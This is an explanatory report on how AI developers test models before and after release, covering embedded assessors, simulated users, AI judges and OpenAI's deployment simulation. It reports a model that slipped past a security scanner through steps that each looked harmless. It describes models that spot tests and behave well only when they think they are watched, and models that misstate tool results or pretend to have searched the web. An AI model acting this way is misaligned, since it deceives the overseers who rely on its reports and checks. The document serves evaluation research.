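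During research, OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment. Before staff can use it for ordinary work, the company tests whether it tries to get around restrictions, and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves. During staff use, the model can reach the internet, company messages and source code, and what happens at this stage helps OpenAI decide whether to release it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and reviews the warnings its monitoring produced during staff use. After release, people and AI agents look for misuse across accounts. OpenAI offers some models with advanced skills in cyber defence or biology only to vetted users.

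OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. In one case, the model got around a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable alone. OpenAI paused internal use and built new tests from the incidents.

This is a better response than the one in April 2025, when OpenAI overruled its testers. But a model that evades a scanner is an obvious security problem. The staged process might not catch a less obvious problem, such as a model that is a little too agreeable, because OpenAI's employees are unlike most of its users and probably don't often ask a work assistant for advice about their marriage.

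### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can't see most of this evidence, so developers have begun to let independent assessors work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can remove confidential information, however, and did so in the first report from this arrangement, which covered the speed of Anthropic's research. METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and to say whether its conclusions depended on it.

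In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

- Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), says that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
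- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of this. They objected that assessors couldn't read the company's internal messages and could speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

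Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential details. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

None of the four assignments involves testing a model with users. Several other parts of the release process do involve people using a model, but they measure different things.

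| Step | Who uses the model | Is it a test with users? |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on testing before launch | In-house experts | Only with experts, who give their impressions |
| Staff use | Employees doing their own work | Partly, but monitoring mainly looks for dangerous actions by the model |
| A/B test | A small share of live users | Yes, but it may measure only approval and usage |
| Vetted access | Approved specialists | No, it limits who could misuse the model |
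| Analysis of production conversations | The public | No, it observes ordinary use without a comparison group |
| Embedded assessment at OpenAI | Nobody outside the assessment | No, it examines models, training and safeguards |

Transluce's review is the most relevant to the problem of April 2025 because it covers whether OpenAI's tests would catch a manipulative model. To find out whether a model is bad for its users, an assessor would also need A/B test results, notes from uneasy testers and a sample of production conversations. In April 2025 only OpenAI had all three, and nobody outside the company could question its decision to release the update until the public already had it.

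## Simulated users, AI judges and replayed conversations

Studies with people can take months, but a developer may want to compare several versions of a model in an afternoon. Developers therefore often have one language model play the user and another mark the answers. They can also replay conversations that people had with an older model to see how a new model would have replied. These substitutes are useful only if their results roughly match those from studies with people, and several recent studies have checked whether they do.

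### Simulated customers who are too helpful

The simulated patients in the British medical advice trial did better than the human participants. Simulated customers have a similar effect on τ-bench, the benchmark of tool-using agents that must follow set policies. In each task, an AI agent handles a request to an airline or a shop, such as changing a flight or returning an order, while a language model plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer instead, with three people for each of 165 tasks and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent.

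The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Most general-purpose models were easier to serve than people when they played the customer, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with some of them.

The simulated customers were wordy, polite and well organised. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, where a person would just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to suggest another approach. The agent therefore had less practice with vague or annoyed customers, who account for much of the difficulty of customer service.

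To compare simulators, the researchers gave each one a score out of 100. It averages six measures, four of them about behaviour. For each habit, such as politeness, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × the lower rate / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

GPT-4o's similarity on politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Of the other two measures, one compares the agent's success rates and the other compares the customers' ratings of the agent. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Models that are better assistants weren't reliably better at imitating customers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

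Simulators also gave higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1 and the human customers both rated the same conversations, and GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher by 55% of the scale's range.

τ-bench's automatic scoring, which checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, also disagreed with the customers. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passes failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the automatic score misses much of what customers care about. But a customer can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, so some of those apparent successes may be failures that the customer hadn't discovered.

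### Different simulators and different dialects

Changing only the simulator can make an agent look better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that updated its simulator between two tests could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in its agent.

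The researchers also recruited people in four countries to do 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to those where it had always succeeded, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people at each level.

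| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the overall success rate almost exactly matched the simulation, but only because errors at different levels cancelled out. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the simulation overestimated the success rate by more than 10 points. The gap between the two dialects was widest among speakers aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although the study had only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. The differences between countries could be due to chance.

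Some of the calibration error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task that the agent completes 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks landed in the hardest group through bad luck and would go better on any new attempt. This effect can't explain the gap between dialects, because the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated runs.

Conversations with people and with simulators also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each type and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. When people were involved, the user usually caused the failure, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer who worked only from the simulated failures might never teach the agent to deal with a confused customer.

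### Simulated users who know too much

Some tests of sycophancy have a simulated user disagree with a model to see whether it gives in. Such a test is realistic only if the simulator objects when people would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) checked this using 1,777 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In each one, the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and the study compared the user's real next message with one written by a simulator.

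| The assistant had | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna playing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 8.2% | 27.1% |

A challenge raised real users' rate of pushback by 12.3 percentage points but made no difference to Luna's, which seemed to depend on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view that an AI judge considered wrong, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong.

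As the user in a sycophancy test, Luna would therefore put pressure on a model mainly when the model had made a mistake, and giving in would then often be the right response. Luna poorly simulates the more worrying case, a user who is wrong and insists.

Two other simulators, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, reacted to a challenge about as strongly as people did, but they pushed back much more often overall, and Sonnet did so after half of all challenges. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond to challenges. Huang relied on AI judges to label the messages, and labels from one of two alternative judges showed almost no difference between Luna and real users, so the result needs checking with human labels.

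### Nubank's use of simulation before live tests

An unrealistic simulator can still help choose which versions of a product to test on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, does this for the AI agents that answer questions about its cards. Snowglobe, a commercial simulator, creates simulated customers with different personalities and aims, who talk to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a delivery, Snowglobe generates a plausible reply, so the test never touches a real account. An AI judge marks the conversations, and only versions that meet a standard set in advance can go to a live A/B test.

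To check the simulator, the team compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four earlier versions of an agent. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but put the middle two in the wrong order. The correlation between simulated and real failure scores was 0.74, but two unrelated rankings of four versions would agree this well one time in six. A simpler simulator, built by prompting a language model directly, ranked the best version last.

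The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in total in 89.0% of real conversations, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. Bank staff read 100 unlabeled transcripts and correctly identified 77 as real or simulated.

Even so, the process helped the team find weak versions before customers saw them. The team tested four revisions of a new agent in simulation, and three sent more customers to human staff unnecessarily than the version they were meant to improve. The fourth reduced the rate of unnecessary transfers from 22.4% to 16.0%. In a live test against the bank's previous agent, the new one raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. Its satisfaction score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who wouldn't, rose by 36.69 points.

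Nubank then ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations based on open-weight models. It chose a Qwen model that looked promising but was bad at retrieving information. It improved the model's instructions before testing it live. The share of customers who finished without help from a person rose by a further 8.82 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

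The live tests are good evidence that the chosen agents were better, but weaker evidence about the simulator, because Alcobaça and colleagues report no live tests of the versions that simulation rejected. One of those might have done better. They also report that each version took 4.8 times as long to develop before Nubank used simulation. But this compares two different agents built at different times, and the team may have worked faster on the second because of what it learned from the first. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe. The simulation can't reveal faults in the bank's own systems, because it replaces those systems' replies with invented ones.

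### How often AI judges agree with experts

AI judges mark the results in most simulations, including Nubank's, so the judge has to be good as well as the simulated user. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges. Thirteen reported how often the judge agreed with experts, and the rates ran from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Judges generally did better with a narrow task and a detailed marking scheme than when they rated open-ended text. The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. One judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but its agreement rate was only 51% under a different standard.

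These figures mean little unless we know how often the experts agree with one another. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour by chatbots, six people and an AI judge assessed whether replies broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), nearly as often as the people agreed with one another (88.9%, kappa 0.76). For this task, the judge could therefore replace a person almost as well as another person could.

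Sometimes an AI judge agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a judge comparing AI-written research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge was better than the experts. Suppose each expert independently gives the majority view 70% of the time. Two experts will then agree in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases, while a judge that always gives the majority view will agree with each expert 70% of the time, even if the majority is wrong. The comparison also covered only ten pairs of reports.

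*What Users Cannot See* (2026) raises a similar caution about judging emotional support. Its AI judges had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts' ratings. The two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on the quality that was hardest to judge. Averaging removes some of each expert's noise, which makes the average easier to agree with than either expert.

### Biases in AI judges

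*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 AI judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better answer or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human verdict 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, partly because people called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties. On a measure that gives rarer verdicts equal weight, the judge scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for always giving the most common verdict. Each human verdict came from a single annotator, so some of the disagreement may be noise in the human verdicts.

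Other errors were systematic. Ten of the 12 judges favoured longer answers more often than people did. Judges also tended to favour the first answer and answers from models in their own family. Asking judges to explain their verdicts gave little protection, because they could give reasons that fully supported a verdict people had rejected. A vote among several judges did no better than the best single judge, perhaps because the judges shared some biases.

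Researchers can measure some of these biases with pairs that ought to tie, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) explains. To test for a preference for the first position, they show a judge the same answer twice and calculate

bias = share of verdicts for the first answer − share for the second

If a judge chooses the first copy 40% of the time, the second 10% and a tie otherwise, its bias is 0.30. A developer can reduce this bias by running every comparison in both orders. Favouritism towards related models is harder to measure because their answers may really be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier work that separated favouritism from real differences in quality by using tasks with checkable answers.

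A small sample of human judgments can also correct a judge's overall result. Suppose an AI judge calls 8% of 20,000 answers harmful. Pharmacists check a random 400 of them and call 5% harmful, while the judge flagged 8.5% of the same 400. The corrected estimate is

8% + (5% − 8.5%) = 4.5%

This works well for common faults, but if a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 answers, the pharmacists' sample would probably contain no cases of it.

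### When a model recognises a test

Another weakness of laboratory safety tests is that the model may detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations, but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, the measured failure rate will be 2%. After release, when almost nothing looks like a test, the rate will be about 10%.

Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and training can increase it unintentionally. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3's written reasoning during reinforcement learning on capabilities. The share of safety tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no safety training.

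They also describe a broader habit, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it. For example, it might decide not to break a rule because a monitor could be watching. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence that the model will behave well when it thinks nobody is looking. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it may recognise the test but guess wrongly what the testers want. Training against such reasoning is risky, since the model might only stop writing it down.

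Most ordinary tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real conversations. It identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of tests, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and mistook only 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Without being asked, it mentioned a possible safety test in its reasoning in 1.2% to 26.8% of safety tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

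### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to solve this problem by testing new models on real conversations. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. AI auditors search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
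4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the instructions for the AI judge that will count each one. The share of replies with a fault is the predicted rate after release.
5. After release, the same judges count the same faults in real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the predictions.

The team tried this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. On all three measures of evaluation awareness, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones, much closer than ordinary tests were.

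For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before release. They later improved the method and registered new predictions after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The table shows six of the new predictions, as cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
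| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had run a search. The method predicted a rate about 21 times lower than the actual one, and assuming the previous model's rate would have been much closer.

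### How good the predictions were

Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts the same as a rise from 10 to 100. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The correlation makes the method look more precise than it was, because some faults are hundreds of times as common as others, and predictions that were all wrong by a factor of three could still put the common faults well above the rare ones.

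In 13 cases, the rate of a disallowed kind of content changed by at least half from one model to the next. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where it had found no failures in any of the models and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the method was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

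The tougher baseline was to assume that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation was closer to the actual rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, but nobody can know before release which behaviours those will be.

I would not call the method useless because of this tie, and a developer shouldn't either.

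A forecast that assumes nothing will change cannot predict a new fault. When researchers later tested GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, their automated search found the behaviour in replayed conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is only one example, and the fault was fairly common.

### Tools, missing data and shared judges

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay and the live product. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, some rates still differed from the real ones. If the replay had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team has since fixed what it thinks was the main cause, a difference in the software that generated the replies.

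Tool use is harder to reproduce, because an agent may read files, run programs and send messages, and the results depend on the state of other systems at that moment. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' replies, using the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services.

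The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would give. This is encouraging, but a simulated continuation can look real to a model and still miss a rare failure.

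The main study also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, developers' own applications, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data for improvement. A fault that appears mostly when people upload medical records, for example, would be missing from both the predictions and the check after release.

The same AI judges produced the predicted and the observed rates, so a judge's mistakes can affect both. If a judge misses half of all cases, both rates will be half of what they should be, and the prediction will still look accurate. OpenAI had validated the judges earlier, but some of them depend on the model's written reasoning to show what it intended. The list of 20 behaviours also leaves out ordinary sycophancy, the main fault in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, though the open search might have found it.

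Replayed conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

### A version for outsiders

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish them. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The predicted fault rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The predictions were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

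*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most connected with agents, such as lying about tools, probably because most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, but hiding it from the judge increased the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

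Public conversations can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 public conversations with 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic testing tool that uses invented scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.97). Both may simply measure general quality. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured other models from its developer, OpenAI. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

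### Which questions still need people

| Substitute | What it can help to find out | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Which of many versions are worth testing further, and where an agent breaks down | How often real users will succeed, and which groups will have trouble |
| AI judges | Roughly how common a clearly defined fault is in a large set of answers | Whether the definition is right, and whether experts would agree with the verdicts |
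| Replayed conversations | How often a new model's next reply may show a known fault, and whether it has new ones | What users do after reading the reply, and whether it helps or harms them |

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. If the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators, a developer can have more confidence in the rest of the simulated results. The people should include the groups that simulators imitate worst, or the check will miss the most important failures.

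Replaying a conversation can't show how the user would have reacted to the new model's reply, because the user wrote the last message to the old model and never saw the new reply. A better judge or more data can't fix this. If the new model advises someone to stop taking a medicine, the replay can record the advice but not whether the person would have followed it.
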